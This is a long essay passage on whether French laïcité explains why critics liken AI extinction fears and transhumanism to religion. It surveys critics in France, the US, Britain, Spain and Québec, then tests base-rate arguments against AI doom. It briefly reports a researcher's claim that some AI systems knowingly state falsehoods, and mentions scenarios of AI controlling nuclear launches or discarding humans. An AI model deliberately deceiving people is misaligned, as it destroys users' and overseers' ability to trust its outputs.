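His first argument, however, is not biblical. He calls the most spectacular promises, such as immortality and mind uploading, "not serious" because they come from computer engineers who have applied their own concepts to living things. People first called computers electronic brains, then began to think of the brain as a computer. Eminent scientists may endorse the promises, but being eminent in one field does not guarantee good judgement in another. Large companies may fund them because the promises are good for business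 now, even if nobody ever keeps them. He thinks that people have begun to doubt whether constant innovation counts as progress, and that extravagant promises help to win them back.

Rey uses Genesis to explain what is wrong with wanting the promises to be true. In his reading, Adam and Eve had plenty of other fruit, and God's ban on eating from one tree was an extra gift that taught them that power includes the power not to act. God's power always comes with wisdom and love, but human power can exceed both, so people have to refrain from some things they are able to do. The serpent told Adam and Eve that the ban was a jealous ruler's trick and that breaking it would make them like gods. They ate and became slaves of sin, and Rey similarly expects "augmented" humans to become monitored animals.

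He cites Verily, Google's health subsidiary, which announced in 2017 that it would follow 10,000 people for at least four years, sequence their genomes and have them wear a sensor-filled watch. He then imagines people who depend on implants, and owners who could put down a revolt by switching the implants off remotely. One study of volunteers is weak evidence for that scenario. But the danger he describes, a loss of human freedom, doesn't require a superintelligence.

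Rey also calls transhumanism a modern gnosticism, but he notices the mismatch that troubled Deprez. Ancient gnostics wanted to free the spirit from matter, while modern ones want to use technology to make matter obey the spirit. He takes the idea partly from Eric Voegelin, who thought that modernity was essentially a growth of gnosticism. Rey adds a psychological argument that the more people depend on a vast technical system, the more they compensate with fantasies of being all-powerful, as infants do. He illustrates this with a playground riddle in which the thing that is "small, yellow and very frightening" is a chick with a machine gun.

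Rey made a version of the same argument that year at the Institut Diderot, a think tank named after the editor of the *Encyclopédie*. He repeated the passage about promises that are "not serious" almost word for word, but there he traced the idea of augmented humans back to 1960, when two American researchers proposed altering astronauts' bodies so they could survive in space. Rey suggested that people might now want augmentation for a similar reason, because they have made Earth less habitable. He saw "technological survivalism" in the choice Bostrom presents between extinction and posthumanity.

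Rey compared transhumanists to the serpent in one talk and to survivalists in the other. The difference presumably reflects the invitations rather than a change in his convictions. He told the Bible audience that he knew no Hebrew and would rely on Greek, Latin and French translations, which suggests that he was working to the organisers' theme. A count of religious comparisons in French journals would therefore partly measure what editors and organisers asked for.

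### An anticlerical group that fears the technology

The Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre, which took the title of a 2017 essay from Voltaire, is about as hostile to the Church as French writers get. The essay calls revealed religion an "illusion". If secular conviction leads writers to dismiss AI doom by comparing it to religion, we would expect this group to do so.

Secular writers certainly use the analogy. Pièces et main d'œuvre say that transhumanism recycles the religious promise to make us "like gods", and they call the real religion of our time "the cult of the Mother Machine". Their long mock litany hails a Mother Machine "full of grace" who knows each of her parts by its serial number. They claim more than a resemblance, since they adopt Musso's history of industry as a religion and blame Catholics such as Teilhard for preparing the ground. Part of this genealogy is doubtful.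 They credit the word "transhumanism" to Teilhard and the biologist Julian Huxley, but Rey cites research showing that the engineer Jean Coutrot had used it in the late 1930s.

Pièces et main d'œuvre complain that the Church was making peace with transhumanism, when many people had expected it to fight transhumanism as a competitor. They recall that the bishop of Grenoble attended a meeting on nanotechnology and, as far as they remember, raised no objection. After he left, they heard a relieved researcher say he had been afraid the bishop would say something. They also wanted a firmer stand from Pope Francis in *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, in which he warns people against taking God's place but says that nobody can hold back those with a gift for science.

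Their complaint makes sense only if the technology is dangerous, and they think it is. They warn that science has given humanity the power to destroy itself irreversibly, so that "we must be moral or die". They also defend popular stories about mad scientists. They consider the talk of sacrilege in these stories obscurantist, but see behind it a lucid intuition that the secrets of power can kill. These anticlerical writers can find a religious theme in a warning and still think the warning is right.

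*Machines à mentir* ("Lying machines"), by Pièces et main d'œuvre, quotes a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. The researcher reports that some algorithms know what is true and deliberately say something false. Pièces et main d'œuvre treat this finding as one more reason to oppose the machines, and don't call it a prophecy or a myth. They accuse the researchers who build such systems of hiding their pride, a "muffled jubilation", behind a show of concern.

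*À propos de l'intelligence artificielle*, which Pièces et main d'œuvre published in December 2025, comes closer to dismissal. Cédric Mulet-Marquis, the physicist and lycée teacher who wrote it, asks in passing what concrete proof there is of God. He describes AI enthusiasts as devotees of Progress who will excommunicate heretics and sacrifice future generations to their god. He sees the idea that nobody can stop progress as an updated version of the divine order, equally useful for justifying the power of a few.

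He uses similar language, more briefly, against AI doom. He says some people shout about "the Armageddon of a singularity" in which AI exterminates us, to make everything else about AI look harmless by comparison. He calls this an old technique of manipulation by fear. He also thinks petitions for a moratorium are a diversion, since a delay of one year or ten would not solve any of the problems.

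Yet Mulet-Marquis also expects a catastrophe. He thinks people will give up their autonomy voluntarily and joyfully, as drivers already do when they follow a GPS without thinking, so there will be no computer coup. He predicts killer robots on battlefields within five years, worries about AI taking over the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and says that humans will soon be useless to the machine and get in its way. He rejects the sudden version of AI doom as manipulation, but his predictions are close to the gradual version.

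His grounds for rejecting the sudden version are weak. He declines to discuss how capable AI will become in the next five, ten or twenty years, because he thinks a technical debate would shut out the public. That worry about democracy is fair, but whether an AI could overpower people depends partly on how capable it is, so he has given up the evidence he would need to call the warnings lies. He also tells people who mock AI's opponents as Cassandras to reread the myth, because Cassandra told the truth and nobody believed her, but people who warn of extinction could say the same to him.

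Mulet-Marquis and Rey both argue that many self-declared materialists actually worship the mind and despise the body, though one is defending flesh and blood against the cult of efficiency and the other makes the argument after discussing Genesis. Both also draw on Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the shame people feel before their own perfect machines. A French critic of technology can pick up this way of talking from other such critics, whatever he thinks about God.

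### Does anyone appeal to laïcité?

No prominent French text appears to argue that laïcité requires ministers to keep AI doom out of public policy. Such an argument would hold that AI doom is a creed and that the Republic does not recognise creeds.

The anticlerical writers cite other authorities. Mulet-Marquis invokes Rousseau and Diderot, and calls AI enthusiasts false heirs of the Enlightenment because they would replace the tyranny of aristocrats with that of machines. Pièces et main d'œuvre rely heavily on Freud. At one point they write "en langage laïque" (in secular language), but only to recast the Garden of Eden as the Palaeolithic. French scholars of religion who write about AI may also be concerned with other questions. Mabille (2026), in *Anthropologie du croire à l'âge de l'intelligence artificielle*, discusses an "AI Jesus" that answered visitors' questions in the confessional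 of a Swiss chapel for two months. He worries that trust in the algorithm could replace trust in God.

The absence of laïcité from these texts is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. People seldom cite the culture they grew up in as a reason for what they notice. If laïcité did lie behind the analogy and one writer in twenty said so, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of ten texts mentioned it. The argument may also have appeared in a radio debate or a newspaper column that is hard to find. Since the legal principle applies to the state, a writer who knows the law well has no reason to invoke it against a technology company.

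French critics' silence about laïcité rules out the strong claim that they openly reject AI prophecy on that principle. Secularism may still influence what they notice, which is the first link in the hypothesis. If that influence came from secular convictions alone, religious writers should lack it. The French evidence counts against this, at least for transhumanism. Writers who know theology well also find the religious patterns, and often describe them more exactly, because they can tell a gnostic from a follower of Joachim of Fiore.

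Secularism may still be linked to the analogy in a weaker sense. French Catholics and Protestants also grow up in a country that argues constantly about where religion belongs, and this may make all French writers quick to spot religion, whatever they believe. Comparing secular and religious writers within France can't reveal an influence they all share.

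## How do critics outside France use the same analogy?

Critics in the United States, Britain and Spain also compare AI forecasts to religion, and some are as harsh as any French pamphleteer. If secular and religious writers in France share a sensitivity to religion that comes from laïcité, critics who grew up without it should make the comparison less often, or mean something milder by it. The critics outside France disagree about who deserves the label and what governments should do, and the widest disagreement is between two groups of Americans.

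### An American history of technology and salvation

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the American historian David Noble traced Western enthusiasm for technology to Christian hopes of redemption. The Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez, in *El apocalipsis*, quotes Noble as saying that the connection is clearest in the United States, where an unusual fascination with technical advances goes with a fervent expectation that Jesus Christ will return. Noble adds that the same people often have both obsessions and that many of them are technologists, which observers usually miss.

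Noble's claim is stronger than resemblance because he says that some of the people who build the machines are believers in the ordinary sense, which one could check by asking them. It also suggests why an American would make the comparison, since an American can find religion in technology by meeting engineers who go to church.

Noble was writing about hope, at a time when few people worried that AI would kill everyone. Geraci also wrote about hope, eleven years later. In 2023 an investor used the same comparison to criticize the fear of AI doom.

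### Andreessen's apocalypse cult

Marc Andreessen co-founded one of the first web browser companies and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In June 2023, about a week after the heads of three AI companies signed the statement on extinction, he published a 7,000-word essay in reply to the alarm about AI. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

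Two of Andreessen's arguments in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) have nothing to do with religion. He says that AI can't decide to kill us because, like a toaster, it isn't alive and doesn't want anything. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still selects moves that help it win. He also complains that the people warning of extinction don't say what evidence would prove them wrong. That complaint is fairer, though later forecasts such as *AI 2027* do name milestones that outsiders can check.

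He then says that California is famous for its cults, naming the Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate among others, and that AI risk has become another, with "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". To support this, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts his own comments in brackets.

Andreessen's glosses fit the definition poorly. In the definition, dramatic events change the world, and a purified world follows in which the believers are rewarded. In his glosses, the dramatic events are bans and airstrikes on data centres, which prevent the change. The purified world is one with AI bans, and the reward is that other people admit the believers were right. He describes the coming transformation as "AI utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world", which would include Andreessen himself and almost anybody else who expects AI to matter.

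Andreessen separates sincere believers from people who profit, which the French critics who call AI doom both a cult and a sales pitch do less well. He borrows a distinction from economists who study the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, between "Baptists", who sincerely thought drink was ruining society, and "bootleggers", who made money from the ban. For Andreessen, the Baptists of AI really do fear extinction, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulations that keep competitors out. But he adds that anyone who receives a salary or grants for spreading panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, readers should also discount Andreessen's own claim that AI will save the world, because he is a venture capitalist.

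He concludes that the cult's extreme beliefs "should not determine the future of laws and society". This is close to the argument from laïcité that prominent French texts don't appear to make. He would prefer to let the free market decide the future of AI, according to the summary of a podcast by Andreessen and Casado (2023), *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*.

Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor at a Baptist university in Texas, annotated Andreessen's essay. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill us all, but he points out that invoking cults doesn't answer whether it will. He also notices that Andreessen is inconsistent, calling AI "infinitely compassionate" when he promotes it but only code when he responds to people who fear it.

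### Critics who want to restrain the industry

Andreessen's opponents use the comparison against people like him. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that a "bundle of ideologies" drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The bundle includes transhumanism, belief in the singularity, and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority). They trace these ideologies to eugenics and want researchers to build testable systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

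Torres also calls belief in a coming age of AI a "secular religion". In an essay for The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and secularism, the scholar of religion Suzanne van Geuns reports that Torres thinks it appeals to believers because they are atheists whose lives lacked the meaning that traditional religion provides. This is very close to Aron's account of communism and Nazism. Torres grew up among evangelicals who expected the apocalypse, joined the New Atheists, moved on to the pursuit of superintelligence, and then became an "ardent apostate".

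Unlike Andreessen, who thinks the fear of human extinction is a cult, Torres fears that something like a cult could cause extinction. According to Jacobin (2025), Torres argues that many Silicon Valley leaders want superintelligent digital beings to replace biological humans. If so, the religion makes extinction more likely, since its rich and powerful believers would welcome a version of it.

Gebru and Torres also distrust alignment, the usual remedy proposed for dangerous AI. They argue that a system aligned with the values of Silicon Valley engineers would itself be the danger. They raise a sensible question about whose values count, but their argument doesn't address a system that shares nobody's values.

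Van Geuns dislikes how Torres uses "secular religion". She thinks the phrase works as an accusation of fraud, that people claim to follow science but really follow something that acts like a religion. She says scholars of religion soon learn that trying to rescue dupes usually hides more than it reveals. She treats the term as "not a gotcha but a guidepost" to where people expect miracles from a coming age. She also doubts that the history of eugenics can do what Gebru and Torres want, because eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century and tainted far more than AI. Francis Galton, who coined the word, hoped eugenics would become a religious tenet of the future.

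Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, is a kind of clergyman for atheists, so he can hardly use "religion" as a simple insult. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he finds a hell, which extinction warnings lack. It comes from "Roko's Basilisk", a thought experiment that a user posted on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. In it, a future superintelligence does so much good that it wants to have existed sooner. To encourage people in the past to build it, it tortures forever anyone who knew it might exist and didn't help.

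This resembles damnation in some detail, but it is weak evidence about what people who fear AI believe. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, saying it had psychologically harmed some readers. Epstein calls it larger and more influential than Levandowski's church of AI, but he gives a number of followers only for the church. Levandowski closed the church in 2021, gave its last $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund, and announced a revival in 2023 with "a couple thousand people".

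Epstein thinks tech culture recycles religious stories because people are afraid of dying and want to feel in control. That could explain why Kurzweil takes hundreds of pills a day, hoping to live until the singularity. It less easily explains why people believe a machine will soon kill them and their children, since that belief offers no obvious comfort. Epstein's article doesn't recommend any policy.

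The science journalist Adam Becker is more hostile. He calls Silicon Valley's project a "crusade" in the subtitle of his 2025 book, *More Everything Forever*. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, Becker attacks the promise of endless growth in space with superintelligent AI to meet every need. "Nothing is coming to save us," he writes, and he wants people to deal with global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war themselves. In France, Azaïs made a similar complaint about distraction. Becker's technical evidence includes a chatbot telling him that the Eiffel Tower is visible from Spain, but one wrong answer is very little evidence of what later systems can do.

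### Prophets, God and the Antichrist

In August 2025 the Associated Press compiled a list of quotations to show that Silicon Valley's language was becoming "increasingly religious". The list, which appears in The Independent's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, doesn't show this, because it includes no earlier quotations for comparison and three of the eight people quoted (Kurzweil, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) use no religious words in the passages chosen.

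In this small sample, people in AI mostly use religious comparisons to criticize one another. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, says people who want to build "one true AI" talk as if they were creating God. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's research institute, compares the industry's thinking to what draws people to cults. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the heads of the four big American AI companies "modern-day prophets" who all preach that the technology is so dangerous that they alone must build it. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton talks about actual religion, which he expects to be in trouble once machines can think for themselves. Only the investor Peter Thiel applies religious language to his own view of technology.

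People who take the danger of AI seriously also use the analogy. Tegmark, despite his remark, leads the institute that organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in his 2014 book on superintelligence because of its almost millenarian associations. Both men used the comparison to criticise other people's attitudes to AI, and both still believed that AI could kill us.

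According to Diéguez, who relies on reporting in WIRED, Thiel goes beyond analogy and expects the Antichrist to come soon and unite the nations by playing on their fear of technology. The Antichrist would promise peace and safety, probably through a world government that regulates technology. Thiel believes that faster technological progress helps to hold this off, and that restricting AI could serve the Antichrist. Andreessen also opposes regulation, but unlike Thiel he treats the apocalypse as nonsense and thinks the people who want to restrict AI belong to an apocalypse cult.

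### Britain, Spain and Germany

England has an established church with bishops in Parliament, so critics there did not get the comparison from a separation of church and state. The British anthropologist Beth Singler, who with Watts described the whole field of AI as a possible millenarian project, writes as a scholar of religion and doesn't use "millenarian" as an insult. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, is more combative.

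In *Conjuring the End*, a January 2025 article for international lawyers, Schwarz writes about "techno-eschatology", her term for visions of technology bound up with religious ideas of transcendence, judgement and salvation. She thinks two rival groups in Silicon Valley share it, and calls them sides of the same "quasi-spiritual coin". One group, the accelerationists, wants to build AI without restraint. The other, the effective altruists, tries to do the greatest good for the greatest number, and many of its members now concentrate on preventing human extinction.

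Schwarz's explanation is mainly about money and power. People once learned about the end of the world through revelation, but since the invention of probability theory, experts have produced that knowledge. Those who can credibly claim to know the future gain influence over it. A founder who convinces investors that superintelligence is inevitable, whether it brings doom or salvation, can also raise the value of the company that promises to build it. Schwarz gives the example of an "Apocalypse Ball" that Thiel's investment firm held in October 2024 to celebrate technologies that would transform the world or destroy it.

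This account fits campaigners such as PauseAI badly, as does the French theory that AI doom is a sales pitch. It is most convincing about Andreessen. Later in 2023, after calling the safety movement a cult, he published a manifesto that lists enemies and has many sentences beginning "We believe". Schwarz says the manifesto has "all the trimmings of a biblical narrative".

Schwarz also thinks religious attitudes can be dangerous in themselves. In a remark to Vox that appears in Queen Mary University of London's *Silicon Valley’s vision for AI?*, she said that people will do the worst things for something they hold sacred. That could be true of someone who would build AGI at any cost, or of someone who would bomb a data centre to stop it. She wants room for ideas of progress that don't depend on AI, but she doesn't propose a particular law in either piece.

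Diéguez, who teaches philosophy of science in Málaga, published his essay in the magazine Letras Libres in February 2026. He describes the fears and hopes of Silicon Valley as "milenarismo tecnológico" (technological millenarianism). He sees equally little value in Andreessen's optimism and the predictions of doom, because both sides are too sure about things nobody knows. He considers nuclear war and runaway climate change more probable. He rejects both the predictions and the proposed solutions, but he wants governments to contain Silicon Valley, which he thinks is easier and more urgent than containing AI.

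Some of Diéguez's reasons are good. He describes executives who say that uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe, that only they know how to make it safe, and that regulation would therefore be a mistake, which is a very convenient argument for them. But Yudkowsky, whom Diéguez discusses alongside them, wants to shut their work down. The charge of excessive certainty doesn't fit everyone either. Diéguez mocks the philosopher Toby Ord for putting the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten this century, but this means Ord thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't happen.

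In Germany, according to Kammerer, Jürgen Habermas dismissed such speculation as adolescent, a criticism of its immaturity rather than a comparison to religion. In an interview published by the media arts centre Werkleitz, the speaker recalls that Habermas was surprised and almost shocked by the transhumanist ideas in serious German newspapers in the early 2000s.

Habermas, who died in 2026 (Nicholls 2026, *Jürgen Habermas (1929-2026)*), also had a fairly generous view of religion. In an interview with Steinmetz-Jenkins (2025), *Jürgen Habermas Still Believes in Modernity*, he explained how philosophers had turned Christian ideas of natural law into a secular case for human rights. Someone who believes this can't think that religious ancestry is enough to discredit an idea. He objected to scientism, by which he meant the attempt to build a whole worldview out of scientific results, and to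 politicians who used it to justify rule by experts. He added that this should sound familiar in "the United States of Elon Musk". This objection may explain his dislike of transhumanism better than any concern about church and state.

In *Talking existential risk into being*, the Finnish scholars Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) use Habermas's theory of communication to ask whether the argument that AI could cause extinction meets the standards of truth, truthfulness and rightness. They call the excitement around AI "hype".

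### Québec, where laïcité is also law

Québec is a better test than Spain or Germany because it has its own laïcité law. The law, passed in 2019, bars some public employees, including teachers and police officers, from wearing religious symbols at work. If laïcité produces the analogy, critics in Québec should use it too.

Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, call the promoters of the singularity "messies" (messiahs) and say that some supporters spread such ideas with "un zèle quasi religieux" (an almost religious zeal). They compare believers in the singularity to people who credit prayer when a patient recovers from an incurable disease. They say that an idea about machines doesn't become true because many people repeat it, just as the number of reported miracles doesn't prove that God exists.

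Most of their case comes from the philosophy and sociology of science. They cite Karl Popper's principle that a scientific theory must be refutable, and argue that the singularity comes in so many versions that no evidence could count against it. But they also report that Vinge once expected it in 2023, so at least one version was testable. They also cite Robert Merton's principle that scientists should be disinterested, and it is fair to criticize people with shares in AI companies on that basis. They make the outdated claim that AI only processes what humans already know and can't make scientific progress by itself.

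Like many French critics, they don't distinguish hopes about AI from fears about it. They even list Kurzweil, one of the best-known optimists about AI, among the people who seem worried about catastrophe. They suspect that companies warn about their creations to win the public's trust, and compare this to the alarm over the millennium bug, when many people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. If the singularity never comes, they argue, everybody will be relieved and nobody will complain. But programmers had spent years repairing old software before that date, which may be why so little went wrong.

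They propose scientific education as the remedy, saying that blocking the message would be a mistake and that people who understood the evidence wouldn't need an article like theirs. To show how vulnerable the public is, they cite research on English pupils in which the share who had mastered proportional reasoning fell from about 20% in 1976 to 5% in 2006. This doesn't show that people who reason badly are the ones who believe in the singularity, and most people active in French collapse forums had been through higher education.

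Leroux and Larivée never mention laïcité. They treat the singularity as a pseudoscience, along with astrology and false claims about vaccines, and Larivée has written a book about how the paranormal "manipulates" science. This sounds like secular-rationalist culture, but campaigners against pseudoscience are active in many countries with no laïcité law. The article also isn't independent evidence about Québec, because they say that all three of its parts draw on Ganascia's *Le mythe de la singularité*. Yoshua Bengio, the Montréal computer scientist they cite on the limits of neural networks, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and is now one of the most prominent people warning about it.

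The table compares the critics who have written about AI since 2023.

| Country | Critic | Target | Tone | Policy conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Andreessen, investor | Fear of extinction | Hostile | Let the market decide |
| United States | Torres and Gebru, philosopher and computer scientist | The ideologies behind AGI | Hostile | Build systems for defined tasks instead |
| United States | Epstein, humanist chaplain | Devotion to technology | Amused and critical | None |
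| United States | Becker, science journalist | Promises of salvation by technology | Hostile | Work on climate, inequality and nuclear war |
| United States | Van Geuns, scholar of religion | The "intelligence age" | Analytic | None |
| Britain | Schwarz, political theorist | Accelerationists and effective altruists | Critical | Make room for other ideas of progress |
| Spain | Diéguez, philosopher | Predictions of doom and utopia | Critical | Contain Silicon Valley |
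| Québec | Leroux and Larivée, doctoral student and professor | The singularity | Hostile | Teach more science |

### Who borrowed from whom?

Noble's influence in Britain and Spain is easy to establish, since Schwarz credits his book and Diéguez quotes it. His influence in France is less clear. Lecourt published *Humain, posthumain* six years after Noble's book and also described technology as having a saving, millenarian mission with a religious source. Lecourt could have taken this idea from Noble, but the dates and the similarity don't prove that he did.

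French writers could draw on earlier French work. In 1954, forty-three years before Noble's book, Ellul argued that people had transferred their sense of the sacred to technology. Aron's essay on secular religions is even older. American critics have also had access to Ellul's argument since its English translation appeared in 1964. Writers in several countries also draw on Karl Löwith, a German who wrote his book on progress and Christian eschatology in English while living in the United States. *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, an essay in the international art journal e-flux, uses Löwith to interpret present fears of robot revolt.

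Québec's use of Ganascia is the clearest case of borrowing from France. A stranger case is Thiel, whose talk of the end times is some of the most literal in Silicon Valley and draws partly on René Girard, a French Catholic thinker who taught at Stanford.

Kurzweil, Vinge, Altman and Yudkowsky, all targets of French critics, are American, and so are most of the companies they criticize. If the critics also took the analogy from the United States, the first link in the laïcité hypothesis would be weaker, because an American would have noticed the religious form and the French would only have repeated the observation. Laïcité might still explain why the idea became popular in France.

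### What is left for a French cause?

Laïcité can't be necessary for the analogy, since Andreessen could draw on California's history of cults, Torres on an evangelical childhood, and Noble on American Christianity. People who live among a lot of religion may recognise it as quickly as people whose schools exclude it.

Laïcité could still make the analogy more common in France, or make readers more likely to accept it. No systematic count across languages appears to exist. A simple tally of articles that make the comparison would be misleading, because far more people write about AI in English than in French. If 30 out of 100 French articles critical of AI doom called it a religion, and 100 out of 1,000 American ones did, the comparison would be three times as common among the French articles despite the higher American total. A list of well-known critics who make the comparison can't show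 such a difference, because it leaves out critics who don't make it.

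## Is resemblance to a religion a reason to disbelieve?

Critics who reject AI doom because it looks like a religion are justified only if that resemblance is a good reason to think it is probably false. The inference is equally sound or unsound in France and the United States, however often critics in either country call AI doom a religion.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, makes the inference from resemblance to disbelief more openly than most critics, using three arguments. The first is that the AI apocalypse is "no different than the ones of yesteryears". The second is that people have predicted the end of the world more than 200 times, according to a Wikipedia list, and the world is still here. The third is that the warnings express "repressed ancient anxieties", in which case people would believe them whether or not they were true. These arguments need different kinds of evidence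 and have different weaknesses.

### Guilt by association

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a belief by its origins instead of by the evidence for it. Guilt by association is a similar error, in which people doubt a belief because it resembles false ones. A critic who says only that AI doom resembles the Book of Revelation hasn't given a reason to think the prediction is false.

The Big Bang is an example of a true idea that resembles a religious one. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded a lot like Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported radiation left over from the hot early universe, and most physicists came to accept the Big Bang.

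Resemblance can still be evidence against a claim, but only if false claims are more likely than true ones to have the religious features. Extinction warnings most clearly share imminence, totality and moral urgency with millenarian belief, and an accurate warning that something was about to kill everybody would have all three. Thelot's outline of the apocalyptic plot runs from a corrupt world through prophecy, suffering and mortal danger to a rescue and then utopia. Even that plot can include scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second.

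The likeness may also come from the way people talk about the danger. Briggs (2022) compared AI forecasts with messianic prophecy in *The AI messiah*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to that essay, he passed on an explanation he thought was underrated. The risk may be real but so strange that nobody knows how to describe it, so people fall back on the stories they know, which in a Christian culture include stories about a messiah. If so, the religious plot is a reason to distrust the details of the story, but not to conclude that there is no danger.

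### Two hundred failures

The track record is a more serious argument because it is about how often predictions of the end come true. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a record like this into a probability. The probability of success on the next attempt is the number of past successes plus one, divided by the number of past attempts plus two. With no successes in 200 attempts, the chance that the next prediction comes true is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

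That is much lower than the estimates of most people who worry about AI, but it doesn't justify dismissing the risk, because even a 0.5% chance of extinction means about 40 million expected deaths.

The figure is also flimsy. The list contains no successes, so the numerator in 1/202 comes entirely from the rule, which assumes one success and one failure before counting starts. The 200 predictions aren't independent either. Thelot notes that most of them come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and many are fresh readings of the same few books. Repeated failures of one method are evidence about only that method. If the list represents ten methods of prediction, all of which failed, the rule gives 1/12, or about 8%.

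Laplace used his rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of sunrises, and got about 1.8 million to one. He added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. The rule suits someone who knows only how often something has happened and how often it hasn't. People know much more than that about AI, even if they disagree about what it implies.

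### Which predictions belong on the list?

Putting AI doom on a list of mostly religious predictions is a choice. The same event belongs to many classes, and different classes give it different probabilities, as the philosopher Hans Reichenbach explained in 1949 in a passage quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014).

Briggs chose a narrow class of claims, those predicting that a godlike being will come, perhaps soon, and bring heaven or death depending on how well people prepare. He gave such claims almost no weight because the earlier ones had all been wrong. Readers proposed other classes. A physicist in 1942 could have warned that atomic weapons were coming, and a doctor in January 2020 could have warned that a new disease might kill millions. An Aztec official in 1519 might have heard that strangers had landed in giant boats and that some priests took them for a returning god.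 He could have correctly replied that the priests had a terrible record, but the Spanish held his capital two years later.

Briggs's base rate is a starting point for somebody who hasn't yet looked at the detailed evidence. He accepted that this evidence might reasonably persuade other people, and he wasn't trying to prove that AI is safe.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, which a student of philosophy and religious studies posted on the same forum, sorts predictions by the method behind them. Evangelicals who expect the end soon rely on the Bible, which has no record of producing accurate forecasts. Climate scientists rely on tested models. Of 17 models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming, and 10 matched the observed rate. The student puts AI researchers closer to the evangelicals because they have so often overpromised. A 1973 British report described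 widespread disappointment in the field after 25 years of work. Japan's Fifth Generation project, launched in 1981, cost the government $850 million and ended in disappointment in 1992.

This argument is much better than Thelot's, because a method's record does bear on its next prediction. But in those failures, researchers expected machines to improve faster than they did. Since 2017, AI has instead moved faster than most people expected, as the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander notes in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Anyone who judges by track record now has to count the sceptics' wrong predictions too. The comparison with climate science is also uneven, because the 17 models correctly predicted temperature, not a catastrophe.

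The student also draws a more modest conclusion than Thelot does. She or he argues that the likeness should make AI doom less credible by some uncertain amount and that climate change should rank above it, but that AI still poses "a very real risk to humanity".

Whatever class a critic chooses, its supposed failures need checking. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 health and environmental scares that other writers had called false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, and for another third the science was still unsettled. Only four were cases where a government had acted against something that did not pose the suspected risk, including the American response to swine flu in 1976.

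The count of four is too low for false alarms in the ordinary sense, because Hansen and Tickner left out scares that never led to regulation, such as the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Their cases also can't be used to estimate the probability of AI doom, but they show that people can wrongly come to regard a warning as a false alarm.

### Nuclear war, pollution and climate change

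The track-record argument is stronger when it leaves out religious predictions. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, the essayist Ben Landau-Taylor sets aside Christian millenarians, who expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, and examines predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. He finds that no such prediction caught on with the public before the First World War, but that there has nearly always been a popular one since.

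In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly through air attack. After 1945 people feared nuclear explosions, then worldwide fallout, and in the 1980s a "nuclear winter" in which soot from burning cities would block the sun. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the idea that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s. Fears of exhausted resources, pollution and a lethally hot planet followed. The latest fear is AI.

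This is a fairer class for AI doom than a list of Second Comings, but it isn't clear that every prediction in it failed. Nobody has tested the prediction that a nuclear war would destroy civilisation, because there hasn't been one since a second country acquired the weapons. People may have prevented other predicted disasters by acting on the warnings, which shouldn't then count as failed prophecies. Landau-Taylor himself says that most wealthy countries mandated filters and waste treatment in the 1970s, and that the rivers are clean again as a result.

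Baldwin was wrong that the next war would end civilisation, but the war he feared killed around 7% of Europe's population, by Landau-Taylor's estimate, and bombers did destroy cities. A government that had ignored him on the grounds that predictions of doom always fail would have been badly prepared for 1939.

Anyone who dismisses AI doom because earlier predictions of apocalypse failed must also dismiss nuclear and climate warnings, since the same record counts against them. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, such predictions had been failing for many centuries, but that record didn't help anyone decide what to do about the missiles.

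Landau-Taylor accepts part of this consequence. He thinks a nuclear war could kill a hundred million people without ending civilisation, and that several degrees of warming would cause only moderate problems. But he argues against nuclear winter with evidence about smoke. The oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War didn't send soot as high as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere sooner than the models implied. He also says that each prediction of doom needs to be evaluated on its technical merits, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing any of them on the basis of a list.

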